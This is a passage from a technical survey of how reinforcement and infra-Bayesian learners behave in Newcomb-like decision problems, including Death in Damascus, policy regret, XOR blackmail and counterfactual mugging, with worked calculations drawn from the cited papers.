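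Suppose a learner chooses by tossing a fair coin in each of its first two rounds and happens to try each act once. After that, it always takes the act with the better average. If it got 10 from taking one box and 5 from taking both, it will take one box from then on. The predictor knows this and fills the box every time, so the learner gets 10 in every round and never discovers that taking both boxes would give it 15.

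If the learner's trials paid 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, it starts out taking both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, the average for two-boxing falls below 10 within a few rounds, and the learner switches to one-boxing for good. It gets stuck on two-boxing only if its single trial of one-boxing paid nothing, which happens half the time. Giving up exploration is risky with slot machines, but here it can keep the learner from discovering that two-boxing sometimes pays more.

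A learner can also keep exploring forever on a fixed schedule. Suppose it reserves the rounds numbered by perfect squares for trying the two acts in turn. A predictor who has read the program knows what the agent will do in every round, including the reserved ones. One-boxing then always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5, so the agent takes one box in nearly all the other rounds. Two-boxing would look better only if the predictor could not foresee the agent's experiments. The theorem does not apply to this learner because its policy switches to certain two-boxing in every second reserved round and so never converges.

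### When the policy never settles

The theorem describes what happens if a policy converges, but some policies never do. The simplest example is Death in Damascus, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death has already decided to go tomorrow to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it survives only if Death goes to the other city. The problem is structured like Skyrms's demon, who puts money in the box she expects the agent to leave.

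Suppose surviving gives a reward of 10, and let *a* be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo. If Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability, staying in Damascus has an expected reward of 10*a* and fleeing has an expected reward of 10(1 − *a*). The two are equal only when *a* is one half. Choosing each city with equal probability is the only strongly ratifiable policy and the best one, with an expected reward of 5.

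An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades always favours the city with the higher estimate, so it never mixes evenly and cannot converge. It prefers Damascus until too many deaths there lower its estimate, and then it prefers Aleppo for a while. Switching does not help, because Death always knows which city it currently prefers. At ε = 0.05, it earns 20 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95 a round, even if it spends half its days in each city over the years.

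A softmax learner can mix evenly and often finds the right mixture. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, Damascus pays 10*a* on average and Aleppo pays 10 − 5*a*. The ratifiable policy therefore goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time and earns about 6.67, the most any policy can earn. They lowered the temperature in proportion to n^(−c), where n is the round, and ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each value of c. A run counted as a success if the learner's estimated payoff for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. Always going to Aleppo would give an estimate of about 5. The learner reliably converged as long as the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rates bent sharply at c = 0.5.

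But slow cooling does not always work. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three acts arranged in a circle. Each act gives a higher reward when the agent is more likely to choose the next act in the circle. When the agent chooses each act with probability at least one quarter, each act also gives a bonus, which is larger for acts the agent is more likely to choose.

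The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose all three acts equally often. But if the agent starts near that policy, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325, the acts yield rewards of about 2.06, 1.93 and 1.96. The act the agent already slightly favours looks best, so learning moves the agent further from equal probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges in this problem, provided it explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every act.

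They also report simulations of a more natural game for which they have no proof. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would draw every round and earn 0, but it is not ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. Mixing evenly is ratifiable and earns −3 a round. In five runs with a slowly cooling softmax learner, the probability of playing rock showed no sign of settling. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner at ε = 0.01, the learner kept switching moves and stayed with each for longer and longer, so even the share of rounds in which it had played rock kept rising and falling. Ten runs cannot establish what happens in the long run, but they are consistent with the calculated direction of learning, which has no point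 of rest.

If the shares do settle, Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners like the ε-greedy one, any acts that keep a positive share of the rounds must yield the same reward when the agent performs each of them with certainty. In Newcomb's problem, certain one-boxing yields 10 and certain two-boxing yields 5, so the shares cannot settle on a mixture of the two.

An ε-greedy learner can still one-box in nearly all rounds, even though it keeps exploring. Suppose it keeps running averages, explores very rarely and has an average of 9.9 for one-boxing. The first time it takes both boxes, it gets 15. Two-boxing now looks better, so the learner switches, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. After two rounds at 5 each, the average for two-boxing is (15 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 8.3, and the learner returns to one-boxing. Later explorations yield 15 again and lead to more short spells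 of two-boxing.

Over time, each payoff of 15 takes about one extra round at 5 to cancel out. The learner therefore takes both boxes only about twice as often as exploration alone would require, and the share of rounds in which it does so approaches zero as exploration fades. Its average reward approaches 10, although its policy keeps switching and so never converges. A learner whose early results from one-boxing were unlucky continues to take both boxes instead. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that such a learner's policy will converge to one-boxing, but some of these learners still collect nearly all the money.

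### Is the learner causal or evidential?

In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that repeats whatever has brought high rewards in similar problems, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that this rule leads to the recommendations of EDT and remarks that the proof is trivial. The average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward given that act, and EDT ranks acts by this expected reward. Against a predictor that foresees acts, these averages favour one-boxing.

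The same kind of learner may settle on two-boxing when the predictor foresees only the policy. CDT also recommends two-boxing, but the explanation here is still evidential. Once p is fixed, the box is full with probability p whichever act the agent performs, so the act is no evidence about its contents. An evidential agent that knew its own p would score one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 5 + 10p, and so take both boxes. The tickle defence of EDT relies on the same reasoning.

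EDT gives the opposite answer if the agent compares policies instead of acts, because the expected reward given a policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1. A learner can estimate these values by following each of several policies for a while and recording what each earns overall. Earlier authors had shown that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, and Bell and colleagues contrast their own learners with these. So to predict what an evidential learner will do, we need to know whether it assigns values to acts or to policies.

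*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that calculates the value of each policy on a list and picks the best. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is optimal for these payoffs, and it also plays Death in Damascus optimally. But Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, and they acknowledge that it has nothing to learn in this problem, so the result does not quite show that an agent can learn to one-box by comparing policies.

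Kosoy has suggested that one might keep the classical labels by calling reinforcement learning EDT. She then asks what kind of learning agent, if any, would be CDT. One candidate is a learner that looks inside the opaque box after each round and updates its estimates for both acts. If the box held 10, it credits one-boxing with 10 and two-boxing with 15, whichever it chose. If the box was empty, it credits them with 0 and 5. Two-boxing always gets 5 more, so this learner takes both boxes against either predictor.

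Such a program is easy to write, so a causal learner is possible in that sense. But its rule for assigning credit assumes that the boxes' contents would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. The programmer supplies that assumption, and the learner never tests it. The example supports Kosoy's complaint that CDT needs a causal model from outside the learner.

The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of what the agent did. The agent uses one decision theory to choose, and the overseer uses another to calculate the score. Which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

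### Regret when the environment reacts

Saying that a learner "could have earned 10" compares it with an agent that one-boxed all along and faced a predictor who responded to that. This comparison is straightforward for slot machines, which do not respond to the player's policy. When the environment does respond, there are two possible comparisons, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that learning theorists had mostly been using the wrong one.

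Consider a predictor that goes by the agent's record and fills the box if the agent took one box in the previous round. Standard regret keeps the agent's actual history and asks how much more it would have earned by performing some fixed act in each round. Policy regret asks how much more it would have earned by performing that act from the beginning, with the predictor reacting to the new history. Ignoring the first round, the figures per round are:

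| What the agent does | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | 15 − 10 = 5 | 0 |
| Always takes both boxes | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The agent that earns 10 a round has regret by the standard measure, while the agent that earns 5 has none. Arora and colleagues object that the standard comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the player's original acts while the player performs different ones. A learner could achieve low standard regret by making every alternative look as bad as its current behavior. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

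A causal theorist can defend standard regret, which compares what the agent got with what the other act would have brought, holding the contents of the box fixed. CDT compares acts in the same way. In any one round, the box is already full and the agent could take the extra 5 as well. The agent could not, however, get both the full box and the extra 5 in every round. The objection is therefore strong if we are grading a way of behaving over many rounds, but it does not show that CDT misjudges the act in a particular round.

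Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that its average policy regret will go to zero against every adaptive adversary. An adversary could pick any act that the learner might perform in the first round and punish it with the maximum loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does then. If the learner performs that act with probability p, it loses about p a round on average, while a player who always did something else would lose nothing. The learner's standard regret is still zero, because no later change of act would have reduced its losses.

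An adversary can also exploit a particular learner by copying its calculations. EXP3 is a standard algorithm that chooses among acts at random and adjusts their probabilities as it learns. An adversary can work out EXP3's current probabilities and make the loss from each act equal to that act's probability. Arora and colleagues report that EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all acts equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate. If a player always performed the same act against this adversary, its average loss would shrink to zero.

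Learners can do much better if the adversary remembers only a limited number of past rounds. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each act it chooses for a batch of rounds, and give it only the batch's average result. If the batches are longer than the adversary's memory, most rounds in a batch show how the adversary responds to an agent that keeps performing that act.

With the predictor that looks back one round, a batch of 100 one-boxing rounds earns an average of 10 per round, or 9.9 if it follows a two-boxing batch and so starts with an empty box. A batch of 100 two-boxing rounds averages 5, or 5.1 if it starts with a full box. One-boxing batches therefore average almost 5 more, and the algorithm learns to one-box. Arora and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of acts and a well-chosen batch length, the learner's total policy regret over T rounds grows no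 faster than about T^(2/3), so its average policy regret goes to zero.

Kosoy also expects one-boxing against a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices, but for a different reason. A patient agent that can include such a predictor among its hypotheses will learn that taking one box now leads to a full box later. Against the predictor that looks back one round, two-boxing gains 5 immediately and loses 10 in the next round, so an agent with a discount factor γ above one half does better by taking one box. A learner that counts only the current round's reward and updates after every round never connects the later loss to the earlier choice. Batching lets even such a learner detect the loss, because the loss falls within the batch it scores.

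## Learning with incomplete hypotheses: the infra-Bayesian approach

A predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's last act is simple enough for a patient Bayesian agent to include among its hypotheses, but one that runs the agent's own program is too complex. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex to include among their hypotheses. It replaces complete hypotheses with incomplete ones, which constrain some features of the world and give no probabilities for the rest.

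### Why a predictor breaks realizability

A Bayesian agent has to calculate the probabilities of its observations under every hypothesis on its list and then compare policies, so running the agent takes more computation than running any one hypothesis. A predictor that simulates the agent needs at least as much computation as the agent does. A world that contains the predictor is therefore more complex than any hypothesis on the list, and realizability fails. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy compares this to the paradoxes of self-reference. An agent told what it was about to do might do the opposite, so it cannot have a perfect model of itself.

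An agent cannot finish simulating its own deliberation before it has deliberated, even if it has its complete source code. People sometimes describe the problem as an agent being unable to store a description of itself. That is not quite right, because a program can store its own complete source code, and a short description can generate a very large world.

Theorists can get around this by idealising the agent. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, give it a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe. Another proposal uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Agents with access to such an oracle can include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy considers this fragile because the agents have to agree in advance on an oracle and a type of prior.

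Without realizability, a Bayesian agent can become certain of something false. Suppose the world consists of two bits, the agent considers only 00, 01 and 10, and the truth is 11. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0, and it will bet any amount on that. Kosoy attributes this problem to a Bayesian agent being in effect certain that the world is computationally simple, because all its hypotheses are. Some guarantees still hold without realizability if the world settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she thinks this assumption is unrealistic.

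The failure is sometimes harmless. In a repeated Newcomb problem where the predictor foresees the agent's acts, the hypothesis "one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing yields a thousand" fits everything the agent will ever observe, however complex the predictor is, so an ordinary learner needs no other hypothesis. The learner has difficulty when no simple hypothesis of this kind fits the observations that its different policies would produce.

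### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for a Bayesian agent to compute. The agent cannot believe only that the odd-numbered bits are 0. It could give each even-numbered bit a 50% chance of being 1, but this is a definite prediction, and a wrong one if most of those bits are 1.

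An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the partial belief that the odd-numbered bits are 0 as the set of all probability distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the other bits. With only two possible outcomes, a set of distributions can be an interval, such as "the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45". The sets are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in a set is also in that set. Kosoy took the idea of representing beliefs this way from imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory, and applied it to learning agents.

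The agent then judges each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. Aryal and colleagues test this rule on two slot machines whose payout rates change every round in a way the agent does not know. The first machine's rate is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is always between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent plays the second machine. It keeps doing so even if the first machine has been paying better, because the hypothesis does not connect past rates to the next one. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also choose the second machine, but one whose prior favoured a high rate on the first machine would not.

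An infra-Bayesian agent can have several incomplete hypotheses and a credence in each. It averages over the hypotheses in the ordinary way and uses the worst case only within each one. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.8 to the hypothesis just described and 0.2 to another, on which the first machine pays at least 90% of the time and the second at least 40%. The machines then score

- First machine: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.
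- Second machine: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40.

The agent tries the first machine. If that machine pays much less than 90% of the time, the agent loses confidence in the second hypothesis and goes back to the other machine.

Planning for the worst case need not make the agent absurdly cautious, even though almost anything could go wrong. A hypothesis that rules nothing out has the same terrible worst case for every policy, so it lowers all the scores equally and does not affect the choice. Only hypotheses under which some policies have better worst cases than others affect what the agent does.

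Kosoy uses the worst case because she wants a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent should do at least as well, on average, as the best worst case available under that hypothesis. This is possible only if the set of hypotheses is learnable. A hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole environment to fit it.

### Updating without changing one's mind

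Worst-case reasoning makes updating harder. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. The player wins $1 if it is yellow. Otherwise she has to guess whether it is red or black, and wins $1 if she is right.

Before the draw, she compares two policies. If she plans to name black, she wins on a black or yellow ball, so her chance of winning is 60/90 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. If she plans to name red, she wins on a red or yellow ball. There may be no yellow balls, in which case her chance would be only 30/90, so she plans to name black.

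Now she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, and that of red is between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan, even though she has learned only that the situation she planned for has arisen.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the possibilities it has ruled out. Let b be the number of black balls. For each value of b, the player scores her options as

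- Black: b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3.
- Red: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which falls to 1/3 when b is 60.

The second term in each line is what she would have won on yellow. She names black, as planned. Unlike Bayes' rule, this rule uses utilities as well as probabilities, because the agent has to know what the excluded possibilities were worth to it. A commenter raised this exception to Demski's separation of learning to predict from learning to act.

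### Missing probability

Before the player rescales her probabilities for red and black, they add up to less than 1, because yellow's share has been removed. They form a contribution, which is a function θ that gives each possible outcome x a number from 0 to 1, where the numbers add up to at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution whose numbers add up to exactly 1. Contributions can also represent a predictor. The missing probability is then the probability that what the agent does contradicts what the predictor expects.

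The calculations are easier with losses than with utilities. Let the loss L(x) run from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The expected loss of a contribution is

Σ θ(x) × L(x), summed over the outcomes x,

and the agent judges a policy by the largest expected loss among the contributions in its hypothesis. Missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as a loss of 0. (In the full definition, the set must also be closed and convex and include every contribution smaller than one already in it, down to the one that gives every outcome 0. The smaller contributions never increase the largest expected loss, so they do not affect the choice.)

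The model of a repeated problem with a perfect predictor then works as follows:

1. The state of the world records which policy the predictor expects, along with the agent's observations so far in this round.
2. At the start of each round, the hypothesis leaves the expected policy completely open. The set contains every distribution over the possible policies.
3. If the agent's act fits the expected policy, the rules of the problem give the probability of each possible next observation.
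4. If the act contradicts the expected policy, every next state gets probability 0, so that history has no continuation.
5. When the round is over, the expected policy is completely open again.

An ordinary hypothesis gives the probability of each observation after a history of acts and observations. As Kosoy points out in the AXRP interview, "the predictor will foresee what I do" is not a hypothesis of that form. The model gets the same effect by allowing any prediction and excluding every future in which the prediction turns out to be wrong, which it can do without mentioning the agent's actual policy.

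In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. The table gives the expected loss in each case.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box, as a simpler learner would.

### XOR blackmail

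The model does more work in a problem called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of these two". There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. He writes a letter that demands $1,000 and states that exactly one of the following is true:

- There are no termites, and you will pay.
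- There are termites, and you will not pay.

He sends the letter only if this statement is true. An agent that would pay therefore gets the letter whenever its house has no termites, which is 99% of the time, while an agent that would refuse gets it only when there are termites, the other 1%.

Suppose the letter has arrived. An evidential agent pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there are certainly no termites and it loses $1,000, while if it refuses, there certainly are termites and it loses $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses, because it reasons that the termites are either there already or not, and that paying costs $1,000 in both cases.

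Over many rounds, an agent that refuses to pay does better than one that pays. Both have termites 1% of the time. Refusing costs an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 a round, while paying costs an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Paying never prevents termites, even though every payer who gets the letter finds a healthy house. CDT therefore gives better advice than EDT here, though EDT gives better advice in Newcomb's problem if the goal is to make money.

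An evidential agent can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before any letter arrives. The chance of termites is 1% under either policy, so the choice of policy is no evidence about termites, and the agent would plan to refuse. But an ordinary trial-and-error learner does not compare policies. If it averages the losses that followed each act, it learns to pay, because paying after a letter has always cost $1,000 and refusing after a letter has always cost $1,000,000.

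Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are ordinary environments also have trouble. In such an environment, the probability that a letter arrives depends only on what has happened so far. In this problem, the probability is 0.99 or 0.01 depending on what the agent will do after reading the letter. Kosoy concludes that no ordinary environment fits the repeated problem, and that classical learning agents therefore fail to converge to the best policy.

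To apply the infra-Bayesian model, divide the costs by $1,000,000. The loss is 1 for termites, 0.001 for paying, and 0 for neither. There are two policies and two possible predictions, which give four cases:

- The agent pays, and the blackmailer expects payment. With probability 0.99 the letter arrives and the agent pays. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.
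- The agent pays, but the blackmailer expects refusal. With probability 0.99 there is no letter and no termites, for a loss of 0. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this probability goes missing. The expected loss is 0.
- The agent refuses, but the blackmailer expects payment. With probability 0.99 the letter arrives and the agent refuses, which is a contradiction. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter, and no act has contradicted anything. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
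- The agent refuses, and the blackmailer expects refusal. With probability 0.99 there is no letter and no termites. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter, and the agent refuses. The expected loss is again 0.01.

The worst-case loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses. Uncertainty about the prediction doesn't change this, because it can only produce averages of the figures above. These worst-case losses also equal the average losses of payers and refusers in the real problem.

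The third case shows why the model needs contributions. The blackmailer's prediction is wrong, but the agent's acts contradict it only if a letter arrives. Excluding the whole case would also exclude the 1% of rounds in which nothing exposes the error. Those rounds don't affect the result here, but they can in problems where a predictor's errors are rarely exposed.

### Why "paying prevents termites" has no influence

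An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider the hypothesis that can lead the trial-and-error learner to pay: after a letter, a house has termites if the agent refuses and none if it pays. This correctly describes what the agent will see in every round. But it doesn't specify how often letters come or what happens without one, so the worst case is that no letter comes and there are termites anyway. The loss is then 1 whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to both policies' scores. The agent refuses because of the fuller model.

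The agent might instead consider a stronger version, on which houses that get no letter never have termites. The worst case is then 0.001 for paying and 1 for refusing. If the agent gives this version more than about 0.1% credence and otherwise believes the fuller model, it will start by paying. But about once every hundred rounds, a payer gets no letter and finds termites, which this version rules out. The agent then drops the hypothesis and stops paying.

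The same reasoning covers other hypotheses that understate the loss from paying. Payers lose an average of 0.01099 a round, so any hypothesis on which they are sure to lose less will eventually conflict with the agent's experience. A hypothesis that overstates the loss from refusing would be harder to rule out, because an agent that always pays never tests it. The agent still has to refuse often enough to learn how much it loses by refusing.

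### Does the model only return what went into it?

In an earlier version of the theory, an act that contradicted the prediction led to a state of infinite reward called Nirvana. Because the agent considered only the worst case, it ignored futures with infinite reward and planned as if the prediction would be correct. The agent would never observe a false prediction, so its observations could never conflict with the assumption about Nirvana.

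Chris Leong, who had defended the separation of learning from choosing as an approximation, found this artificial. He asked why a modeller who wants to ignore the cases in which the predictor is wrong shouldn't cross them out by hand. He thought that adding them with an infinite reward, so that they are never the worst case, only appears to solve the problem. The agent one-boxes because the modeller has assumed that the predictor is always right.

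Kosoy's first answer was that the infinite reward is unnecessary. A transition with no probability has the same effect, and she told AXRP that it represents an event the hypothesis forbids. This makes the mathematics more natural but doesn't answer Leong, because the modeller still decides which events to forbid. Leong is also right about Newcomb's problem in particular. Another reader noticed that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves in that problem just like an evidential agent with no credence in false predictions, and a defender of the theory agreed.

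Her main answer was that Leong was judging the theory by the wrong test. She argued that Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where classical approaches to agency fail, and that the classical approach worth testing is reinforcement learning, since CDT and EDT both take the agent's knowledge as given. A classical reinforcement learner succeeds in the original Newcomb problem when it is repeated, but it does not converge to the best reward in every repeated Newcomb-like problem. An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward in those that meet a condition called pseudocausality, which excludes some problems that depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

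This reply rebuts the charge that the device does nothing. In XOR blackmail, the agent can start with only a small credence that it faces a perfect predictor, alongside many other hypotheses, and come to act on that hypothesis because the others fail. Crossing out cases by hand would not allow this, because a learner needs the assumption in a form it can weigh against rivals and give up if the evidence goes against it.

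Leong's complaint still applies to where the hypothesis comes from. Kosoy's result assumes that the agent's prior already contains a suitable model of the predictor. Someone has to put hypotheses with forbidden transitions in the prior, just as a causal theorist has to supply dependency hypotheses. Unlike the causal theorist, Kosoy can say what the agent will achieve if the prior contains the right hypothesis. Leong credited infra-Bayesianism with the insight that CDT and EDT ignore learning, though he expected agents to learn to solve even the problems that pseudocausality excludes.

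### What is proved and what is still a goal

The convergence theorem concerns the model of a repeated problem described above, and it holds for any problem that satisfies pseudocausality. As the agent becomes more patient, the smallest loss it can guarantee in the model approaches the smallest loss it can achieve in the real problem. Policies that are optimal for the model in that limit are also optimal for the real problem. So an agent that has the model among its hypotheses, and has low regret on it, must learn to refuse the blackmailer.

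The theorem does not show how to build an agent with low regret. Kosoy has called infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm. She also demands that a type of belief come with an algorithm for learning it. To meet that demand, the theory needs regret bounds, which limit how much an algorithm can lose while it learns.

Regret here is measured against the best worst case under the true hypothesis, not against the most the agent could have earned given what happened. With the two machines whose rates keep changing, an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first machine happened to pay 0.7 throughout. A learner that does not know the two ranges in advance should still approach an average of at least 0.4.

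When each round starts afresh and the number of policies is finite, a simple but crude approach is to treat each policy as a slot machine and run a standard bandit algorithm such as EXP3. Kosoy objects that such an agent only tries policies blindly and doesn't exploit regularities in the world. The approach also quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible observations grows. An agent that might get any of 20 different letters, and can pay or refuse after each, has 2²⁰ policies to try, which is more than a million.

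Better bounds exist for simpler settings. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies slot machines, each with an unknown set of distributions from which an adversary may choose a new one every round. She gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret for certain families of these sets. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to a broader class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. Their bounds limit how many rounds the agent needs, but do not reduce the computation required.

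Both papers use sets of full probability distributions. Modeling XOR blackmail also requires missing probability and a hidden state that records the prediction. Kosoy wrote in her exchange with Leong that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such models, though she thought it very likely that one exists. She noted that even ordinary hidden-state models, which have no ambiguity, are hard to compute with.

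Another obstacle is traps, which are mistakes that the agent can never undo, like the first act that Arora and colleagues' adversary punishes forever. An agent cannot learn whether an action is a trap without risking it, so theorists usually assume that traps do not exist. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses do not remove this difficulty. A review of the theory, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, treats traps as an open problem and reports that its author could prove only fairly weak general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners.

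### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which every round starts afresh. As a check, they gave it a single complete distribution instead of a set of distributions, and it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly on four bandit problems.

The agent's 55% threshold in Newcomb's problem follows from how the predictor responds to its policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With payoffs of $1 and $10, the policy earns an average of

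11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This increases with p whenever α is above 0.55. The agent has nothing to learn in this problem and no ambiguity about the prediction to resolve, so the test involves none of the features that distinguish the theory. Aryal and colleagues say that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but they do not test their agent on XOR blackmail, where the difference between it and EDT would show.

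Their last experiment does involve learning. One of two slot machines pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent does not know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which machine is which, but it assigns no probability to whether the world is risky and plans for the worse of the two possibilities. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the machine with the higher expected payoff.

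| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

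The figures fit a run of 100 pulls in which the dangerous machine has a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull. Choosing the better-paying machine then gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 per pull in a risky one, so avoiding it is better whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent whose credence in the danger is above 4% therefore acts as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian one. The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage in the third row because the danger there is nearly certain but the Bayesian agent's credence in it is below 4%.

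A median regret of 39.6 means that in a typical safe world the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse machine 99 times out of 100. It had learned which machine paid more often and then avoided it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that, by the usual standard, its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret does not go to zero. Measured against the worst case the agent plans for, this behaviour is close to the best available, because the machine it settles on pays 30% of the time in both safe and risky worlds.

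## Problems whose rules experience may never reveal

An agent that gets blackmail letters can learn the results of paying and refusing by trying each for a while. In other problems, an agent can learn less from experience, because what it receives in one situation depends on what it would have done in another. The best known is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that is honest and never wrong, tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent faces the choice after the coin has landed tails and Omega has asked for the $100.

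CDT refuses, because paying costs $100 and brings about nothing good. EDT also refuses. The agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence that it will receive $10,000. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing, and both theories would endorse signing. Nesov rules this out. His agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, and it will never meet Omega again.

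One of Nesov's readers suggested a more ordinary case. Two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. A woman is out, so her friend Bob buys her one for $100 of his own money. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought she owed it to him. Others replied that she has a friendship to maintain and may want Bob to do such favours again. One reader was also unsure whether Bob would have given her a prize only if she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. In Nesov's version, the ordinary reasons for paying are absent, and the prize explicitly depends on whether the person would have paid after losing.

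### Could an agent learn the mugger's rule?

In her 2019 comment under Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that learning with incomplete hypotheses solves XOR blackmail but not counterfactual mugging. None of the learner's hypotheses could express that Omega responds to what the agent does in a counterfactual world. She added that it was unclear how any agent could learn this from observation.

Suppose the game repeats. An agent that always refuses never receives anything on heads, which fits the hypothesis that Omega never pays anyone. An agent that pays for a while and then refuses will notice that it profited from heads only while it was paying. This fits the rule that Omega rewards agents that would have paid if asked, but it also fits a simpler rule, that Omega rewards agents that paid the last time it asked. To separate the two rules, the agent needs rounds in which the coin lands heads and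 it would have acted differently from last time, but its history of acts and observations does not record what it would have done.

Kosoy suggested letting the agent precommit as a remedy. If it binds itself before each toss to pay or to refuse, that commitment is an action recorded in the history. The agent can then compare the rounds that landed heads after each kind of commitment, and even a simple learner could discover that committing to pay earns far more.

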